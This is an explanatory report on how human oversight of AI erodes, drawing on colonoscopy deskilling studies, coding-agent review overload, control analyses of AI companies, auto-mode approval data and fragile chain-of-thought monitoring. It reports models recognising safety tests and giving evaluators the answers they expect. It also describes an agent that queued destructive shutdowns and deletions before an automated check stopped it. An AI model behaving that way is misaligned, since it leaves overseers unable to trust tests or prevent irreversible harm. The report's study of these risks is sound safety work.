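The doctors' skill may not have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, though total workload may have risen by less, since the doctors were no longer doing the screening. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

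The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Their median age was 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas are much more common in older people. More of the new patients were men, which should have raised the rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or older, and they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

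The rate with the software on does not show whether the doctors lost skill. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates should be lower than the earlier one, with the assisted rate somewhat higher than the unassisted. The same pattern would appear if the doctors had become worse and the software had made up half of the loss. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if chance had pushed those initial rates up.

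Some critics accepted the fall but objected to calling it deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal with the same title as the study. Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend recording performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular "AI-off practice".

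Recording the two rates separately would have shown the fall in Poland. The case for practice without AI is weaker, because the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their rate was lower on those days. Practice may also need feedback, as Bainbridge argued, and a doctor who misses an adenoma seldom finds out. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

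### The Norwegian trial and other later evidence

A Norwegian trial has since followed doctors before, during and after a period of using detection software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

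| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the researchers found neither deskilling nor the lasting improvement they had expected.

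The result does not directly contradict the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software entirely when the researchers retested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. It is also possible that the Polish doctors never lost any skill. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are also imprecise enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, so the differing results do not come from rival groups.

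The effect would matter for control even if doctors' skill returned after a hospital removed the software. Doctors need to catch the software's mistakes while it is in regular use, which is when the Polish study found the lower rate.

Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, although the doctors may have been improving anyway. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result "a reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with the software improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

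*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence so far makes it plausible that doctors search less carefully while AI is part of their routine, but it doesn't show that experienced doctors permanently lose the skill.

### Programmers who learn with an assistant

Bainbridge's concern about the next generation is separate, because people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced workers already have. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI chat assistant that could write the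 complete solution on request. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported the research through its fellowship programme. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, a skill people also need when checking AI-written code. Programmers without the assistant typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it, and fixed them on their own. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster on average, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to it.

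Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
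| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Two of the three better patterns scored about the same as working without AI. People in the first and last rows both had the assistant write their code, but only those in the last row then asked about it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, had similar results. Heavy AI use was associated with good results on the task even when people engaged little, but heavy users who stayed engaged did substantially better in the follow-up.

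The randomisation supports the overall difference in quiz scores but not the comparison between patterns of use, because people chose how to use the assistant. More curious or more capable programmers may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. One group also had only two people, too few to show much. The trial lasted about an hour and used paid volunteers who did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with coding agents, which require even less participation, but they did not test this.

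### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee side effects, while reading more text than anyone can absorb. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as habitually approving whatever a coding agent asks to do. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

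The decline could also affect the AI. If developers train a system on reviewers' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The system then produces more of them, and reviewers look even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

Their general claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise agents. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study but not the Norwegian trial. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent as it carries out a plan. The distinction is reasonable, but the three-year colonoscopy study suggests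 that experts can keep their skills while using at least some kinds of AI.

The paper proposes six groups of remedies. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, so the support for these remedies comes from earlier work, much of it in other fields.

| Remedy | Example | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions found less overreliance. |
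| Better-designed decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. | Practitioners' advice and early research on agents. |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers plant known errors and see who catches them. | Airports use a similar method with baggage screeners. |
| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI. | Bainbridge proposed it in 1983. Days without AI did not prevent the Polish fall. |
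| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers switch between tasks. | Studies of vigilance and of people monitoring automated systems. |
| Job design | Reviewers gain nothing from approving. | Mainly theoretical work on effective oversight. |

Mitchell and colleagues label two of the monitoring measures as new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They call for researchers to evaluate such measures and recommend combining several, because no single one is likely to be enough.

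Some of the remedies may be hard to put into practice. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. It is also difficult to make people work without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers who know that managers are timing each review can leave the page open for longer.

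Bainbridge pointed out another drawback of planted errors in 1983. If managers artificially increase a computer's failures to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem because a fake weapon in an X-ray image does not make the scanner seem faulty. But a fake mistake in an agent's work makes the agent seem less reliable than it is, so reviewers may waste attention on sound work. They may also learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those.

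## Coding agents at AI companies: review that falls behind the work

Even skilled, attentive people can lose track of an AI system's work if there is too much of it to read. Software companies now face this problem with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human input.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, takes the figure from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also said its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

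The company did not say how much of the code goes into use without human editing, or what counts as a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The factor of 45 measures volume, so writing the same program in twice as many lines would double it, but volume also determines how much reviewers have to read. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take more than 22 hours a day. Hiring more engineers would not help, because the figure is an average per engineer. Unless much of the new code never needed reading, people must be reading it far faster, leaving part of it to machines, or skipping some of it.

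Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) puts the figure for February at 0%. According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026), the 26% covers tasks that reached a level of automation Anthropic calls AL4, and Claude takes part in more than 90% of research and development. Montoro lists experiments, training data, automated evaluations, safety audits and code review among its tasks. Claude therefore helps check code as well as write it, and some of its work goes into the tools Anthropic uses to judge AI models.

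### Four times the work, twelve times the flaws

An example with invented numbers shows why more work can weaken control even if the model stays the same. Suppose a company's reviewers can carefully check 200 changes a day and must hurry through any beyond that. One change in 100 contains a serious flaw. Careful review misses 20% of these flaws, and hurried review misses 80%.

At 150 changes a day, the changes contain 1.5 flaws and reviewers miss 0.3, or about one every three days. At 600 changes a day, the changes contain six flaws. The 200 changes that get careful review contain two of these, and reviewers miss 0.4. The other 400 contain four, and reviewers miss 3.2. Reviewers therefore miss 3.6 flaws a day, twelve times as many as before, when the number of changes has only quadrupled.

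A better model helps, but if it made half as many serious mistakes, reviewers would still miss 1.8 serious flaws a day, six times the original number. To bring that back to 0.3, the model would have to cut its rate of serious flaws from one change in 100 to one in 1,200.

Managers could easily mistake the decline in review for an improvement. The reviewers catch 1.2 flaws a day at the lower volume and 2.4 at the higher one, so a monthly report would show them catching twice as many, even though the share they catch has fallen from 80% to 40%. Calculating that share requires an estimate of the total number of flaws, which managers could get by having someone recheck a sample of approved changes, for example.

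The company could organise the work differently.

| Arrangement at 600 changes a day | Serious flaws that slip through each day |
|---|---|
| Review 200 carefully and hurry through 400 | 3.6 |
| Hurry through all 600 | 4.8 |
| Carefully review the riskiest 200, which contain five of the six flaws, and hurry through the rest | 1.8 |
| Carefully review 200 and hold back the rest | 0.4 |

Holding changes back is the safest choice, but the queue grows by 400 a day and the company loses most of the speed it wanted from the agents. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Once one step of a process becomes very fast, the slow steps determine the pace. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, writing it 45 times as fast makes the whole job less than five times as fast. Review then takes up more than 90% of the time, so a company in a hurry will try to shorten it.

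Real reviewers do not suddenly become careless at the 201st change, and automated tests catch some of the flaws they miss. Engineers lose control when they can no longer trace such flaws or remove them in time, so a missed flaw is not in itself a loss of control. Engineers can usually restore an earlier version of a program, so the intervention window for bad code is often long. It is much shorter if the code deletes data or publishes a password, and it shrinks as more changes depend on the flawed one.

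### Who reviews AI-written code

Public evidence on review comes mostly from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes, called pull requests. According to Anthropic, the share of projects there with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated pull requests with human-written ones in the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Human-written pull requests were more likely to be reviewed only by people. When people did take part in reviewing an agent's work, they often gave the agent further instructions instead of judging the code independently. Counting reviews or comments can therefore overstate the amount of human oversight.

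GitHub hosts hobby projects as well as professional ones, so it is not a good guide to what happens inside AI companies. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the person who ran the agent may have read it before submitting it. Anthropic's published policy is that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases.

Companies can give part of the review to AI to cope with the volume, but early results are mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In a controlled experiment, expert developers who received AI-written reviews looked at different parts of the code and found more minor problems. The reviews did not help them find additional serious problems, save time or feel more confident. In a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, developers acted on many automated comments but also complained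 of wrong and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close.

If the experiment's result held in the invented company, the company would miss serious flaws just as often with AI-written reviews as without them. Stronger reviewing models may do better. But if the reviewing model misses the same kinds of flaws as the model that wrote the code, its review will catch fewer flaws than its overall accuracy suggests.

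### A control analysis of an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, is the most detailed analysis of how control over internal coding agents could fail. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Ordinary software bugs count only if they contribute to that state. This definition is close to functional loss of control in one kind of workplace.

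Carlucci and colleagues analysed what could still go wrong at an imaginary AI company with substantial safeguards. They based the company on AI companies' published documents and on enacted laws. At this company, people review agents' code before it joins the shared codebase and must approve any command that is not on a permitted list. At least some agents run in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what they can reach. AI monitors read records of the agents' sessions and pass a small number to human staff.

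They used three methods from safety engineering instead of estimating probabilities, because nobody has an accepted way of dividing loss of control into steps whose likelihood can be measured, and there are no past catastrophes to count. Each method looks for a different weakness.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks a company's published policies for gaps, as if they were the early design of a machine. For every control, analysts ask who operates it, what it acts on and what information comes back. This produced about 50 findings. The documents described monitoring and access limits in some detail but were much vaguer about who was in charge. They mentioned a power to pause or restrict a model without naming anyone who holds it. They named an executive who can authorise temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody with a matching power to narrow its use.

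The documents also did not identify who writes and updates the rules that sandboxes and command lists enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so each could approve a small, sensible exception without anyone noticing how far the rules had loosened overall. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, and Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot confirm it.

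System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Barrett and colleagues also use, maps who can give orders to whom and what each can see. In the imaginary company, a safety team oversees the software engineers and the coding agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the codebase. The analysts then consider how each order could cause harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed, or lasting too short or too long a time.

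One result is that a stop command can come too late. The safety team shuts down a running copy of the agent, but the agent has already done the damage. This can happen because the team recognised the danger but its procedures took too long, or because the warning sat in a queue.

Published figures suggest that such delays are realistic. OpenAI has reported that staff review flagged sessions of its internal coding agents about 30 minutes after they end. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median stretch of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, at about 45 seconds. Only about one stretch in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes at the start of 2026. These figures come from different companies and systems, but if they are at all typical, an agent has usually finished by the time anyone in the safety team looks. By then it is too late to stop the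 agent, and control depends on whether staff can reverse the results. Longer sessions have the same problem if the monitors wait for them to end. The imaginary company avoids this delay for its most autonomous agents by using automatic checks that block risky actions as they happen.

Barrett and colleagues classify the causes of control failure by where they occur in the control loop, so the late stop command counts as a delay. Their framework covers a simple arrangement and does not yet fully address groups of agents, AI systems that alter their own training, or control shared between people and AI. An AI company whose model helps build its successor may have all three at once.

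### How sound safeguards can weaken

Analysts using the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, assume that everyone is doing an acceptable job and look for ways that ordinary variations could combine into something dangerous. In the imaginary company, the riskiest point is the decision to accept a change into the codebase. That decision depends on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score, which may arrive after the reviewer has decided. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns by which control could erode.

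Over months, staff grant exceptions to permission rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as pressure to be productive and weariness with false alarms, so the safeguards weaken at the same time.

When several checks get worse at once, the combined effect can be much larger than the decline in any one of them. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of flaws, so that one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate triples to 30%, 27 flaws in 1,000 get through, which is 27 times as many as before.

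Anthropic's customers have accumulated exceptions in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. AI companies face similar pressure to reduce interruptions, although these figures describe customers' settings rather than the companies' internal policies.

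**A model upgrade makes existing monitoring out of date.** Staff tune their monitors to the current model's behavior, which changes suddenly when a new model replaces it. Suppose the old model rarely worked for more than ten minutes, so staff treated longer sessions as suspicious, but the new one routinely works for hours. The monitor now flags nearly every session, and if staff raise the threshold to reduce the alerts, they may lose a useful warning. The new model can be better aligned than the old one and still leave its overseers with an outdated process model.

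**Agent-written code becomes the standard.** A coding agent reads the existing code before it writes more. As agent-written code accumulates, agents and reviewers increasingly judge new code against it. For example, an agent might habitually treat a missing payment record as a payment of zero, write tests that expect zero, and document this as normal. A reviewer who later questions the practice will find that the tests, the documentation and the rest of the code are all consistent with it. Companies that rely on tests instead of reading the code are especially exposed to this problem.

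**The agent's explanation anchors the reviewer.** A reviewer usually receives the code with the agent's account of what it does and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the reviewer then tends to confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. The overload in the invented company comes from a lack of time, but this tendency does not, so it could affect even a careful reviewer with a light workload.

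This is a form of automation bias, and it can affect later steps too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure in the review system it proposes. An agent links a minor change in a program's appearance to an unrelated problem report, and the developer accepts the link because the description looks authoritative. Other agents then summarise the change in light of the wrong report and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. The paper also cites a finding that developers ultimately keep only 52% of AI suggestions, which suggests that they do reconsider some of what they first accept.

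An explanation can also help a reviewer, since a mismatch between the agent's description and what the code does is a useful warning. Reading the code first might keep that benefit while reducing the anchoring, in line with the experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which people recorded their own view first.

All four patterns remain hypotheses. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is meant for people who can watch how work is done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how companies intend to work. They did not confirm that any pattern occurs, and they declined to rank the patterns by likelihood or severity. Other analysts could reasonably have modeled the system differently. Language models suggested some of the candidate scenarios and patterns, which may have skewed the selection.

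The researchers dropped a pattern in which agents leak data through side effects, because the company's safeguards made it unrealistic, and another that turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. They assumed that no agent was trying to defeat the controls, so the analysis is a poor guide to rogue behaviour but well suited to studying what can go wrong without it.

### What experienced users do differently

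Data on how people supervise coding agents are less discouraging than the four patterns might suggest. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code, which at the time by default asked users to approve each action. Users could also approve all actions automatically or interrupt the agent while it worked.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
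| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The newer users had fewer than 50 sessions for the first measure and around 10 for the second. The figure of over 40% is for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users therefore approved fewer actions individually but stepped in more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in their method of oversight, from approving each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when something went wrong. That reading is reasonable, because a user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, and one who no longer does can still keep control by watching. If users had simply stopped overseeing the work, interruptions would probably have fallen as automatic approval rose.

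But the figures do not establish that oversight stayed equally strong, because interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall. Suppose a new user's turns average four actions and an experienced user's average twelve. The new user then interrupts 1.25 times per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.75 times, even though the experienced user's rate per turn is almost twice as high. Anthropic did not publish the comparison per action.

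People also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, so experience may not explain their habits. A count of interruptions also leaves out the times when a user should have stepped in but didn't.

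Anthropic's staff intervened less in Claude's work between August and December 2025. The average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because better work needs fewer corrections, rather than because they paid less attention, but a task counted as a success can still contain a flaw nobody noticed.

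People were less involved in more complex work. When agents that other companies had built on Claude worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers had further checks in place.

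*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, also found that users were actively involved. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when they had the agent write all the code, which is known as vibe coding. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. Vibe coders may have less experience or choose different projects, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Still, users can often object to what a program does without noticing that its code is insecure.

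The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The difference may come from the tasks or how the researchers defined a request for clarification.

### Approval as a habit

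Newer evidence weakens the case for requiring users to approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to constant requests. Anthropic says that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

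To test carelessness more directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

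Anthropic compared the human reviewers with "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers may have been less careful than professionals protecting their own code, since they had nothing at stake in the test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It supported the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The fall from 17% to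 5% within a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it matches Bainbridge's point that people cannot keep watching closely when little happens.

Auto mode became the default for many users in August and is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Like the automatic limits in share trading, it worked without a person having to notice the danger in time.

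Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans come up less often than commands, and they describe a purpose that the user can judge. This supports the view that people can still oversee the work by making decisions at different points.

Auto mode also produces more finished work, which still needs review. Business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. In the invented company, an increase from 600 to 750 changes a day would raise the number of missed flaws by a third, from 3.6 to 4.8. The automated check covers dangerous actions such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. It is not designed to detect a harmless-looking change that calculates customers' bills incorrectly.

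Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experimental results suggest that this will work better if review requests are rare enough for each one to get attention.

### Measuring the reviewers

A company can test whether human approval has any effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than company policy states. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and having someone recheck a sample of their decisions. It also recommends planting errors in some of the proposals reviewers see, and blocking those actions in advance so that they can't be carried out if a reviewer approves them.

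For agents that work alone and call on a person only when necessary, the paper proposes measuring the handover. A company would record how long the person takes to respond, how much longer they need to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. These are parts of the intervention window that a log of approvals would not contain.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI companies, including the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker find weak points, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish only totals or edited versions and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

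## Safety testing and monitoring: evidence that becomes less informative

Even careful reviewers can lose track of a model if the evidence they see becomes less informative. Developers test a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate when something goes wrong. All three depend on features of today's models that may not last. For example, many models work through hard problems in readable text, and a developer trying to make a model faster or cheaper may reduce that text without meaning to weaken oversight.

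The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how long such features are likely to last. Its paper *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as a literature review and AISI's own analysis. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

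Taylor's summary of the report counts more than twenty ways this could happen. In its ratings, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The researchers are more confident about the overall direction than about any single problem. That is reasonable in principle, because if five independent problems each had a 20% chance of occurring, there would be a 67% chance of at least one. But the real problems are related, and a single problem might not disable every kind of oversight.

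The report covers five sources of evidence about a model.

| Source | What overseers learn | Why it is informative now | Weakening so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model does in tests and in use | Tests resemble real use | Measured |
| Chain of thought | How the model reaches an answer or a plan | Hard problems require written reasoning | Measured |
| Internal activations | Which concepts the model is processing | Researchers can match patterns to human concepts | Mostly predicted |
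| Memory | What the model carries over between sessions | Systems store it as text | Mostly predicted |
| Honesty training | What the model reports about its own work | Honesty learned in training carries over to real use | Unclear, because the methods are new |

AISI's companion article, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. The interviews and ratings are judgements about the future, so the measurements that AISI and the developers published later in 2026 are stronger evidence.

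### Tests that no longer resemble real use

A safety test is informative if a faulty model would probably fail it and a sound one would probably pass. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault, and that a test catches 90% of the faulty models and passes all the sound ones. Then 910 models pass, of which 10 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.1%. If the test later catches only 30% of faulty models, 970 pass, of which 70 are faulty, and a pass lowers the chance only to 7.2%. The pass rate has risen from 91% to 97%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would see an improvement.

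A test can become less informative simply because people give the model longer jobs. Suppose an agent has an independent 0.5% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. About 5% of ten-step test runs would contain a serious mistake, compared with about 63% of real jobs lasting 200 steps.

In longer runs, harm can also build up from steps that each look acceptable. A customer service agent might grant a series of small refunds, each within its limit, that add up to more than the customer paid. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that checks on single moments miss this kind of accumulating risk, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that some warning signs emerge only in aggregate or drift over time.

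Models have also become better at recognising tests. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The figure does not measure how often the model then behaved differently. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

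When a model recognises a test, the results can be less informative even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Office workers who recognise a fire drill walk out calmly, so the drill reveals little about what they would do in a real fire. Similarly, a model that correctly concludes that a patient's record is fictional may treat a missing allergy entry as part of the exercise. The testers then do not learn whether it would query the same gap in a real record.

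More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for the company's coding agent, Codex, to test GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. Such a test resembles the work people already give OpenAI's models, but it can't include uses that customers invent after release.

Even a realistic test can come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company's staff may use a new model for months before customers do, and a test just before release gives no protection during that period. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

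Monitoring a model's actions in real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. Taylor describes it as a minimum for oversight, adequate when a harmful action is easy to recognize. An order to delete a customer database would stand out in a log. At the bank with the three-month-old list, the log would have shown only account closures, which the staff expected to see.

### Why written reasoning helps overseers

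A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The bank's agent might have written that the list was three months old and that it had no newer one. A person or a monitoring program that read this could have stopped the job before the first closure.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as misconduct.

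Written reasoning is most dependable when a model cannot solve the problem without it. A conventional language model runs through a fixed series of layers for each word it produces. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. Overseers can read those results too. When the model can solve the problem without writing, the text may leave out the step that mattered.

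Several ordinary engineering choices can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Engineers may train the model to write less because each word takes time and money to generate. They may build an architecture that does more calculation before each word. Or they may reward reasoning that looks tidy, which teaches the model to produce tidy text whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

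### From the 2025 warning to the 2026 measurements

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues), a joint position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. They called this reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. They noted that the text is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning and could drift away from natural language. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor it.

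The first broad measurements were fairly encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, used three kinds of test. The first changes the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The second checks whether the monitor can work out how the model reached its answer, and the third checks whether it can detect some property of the result. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which presents the same results, adds that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs.

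In March 2026 OpenAI examined how well models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning text, an ability it calls controllability. The models showed little controllability, and OpenAI judged it unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

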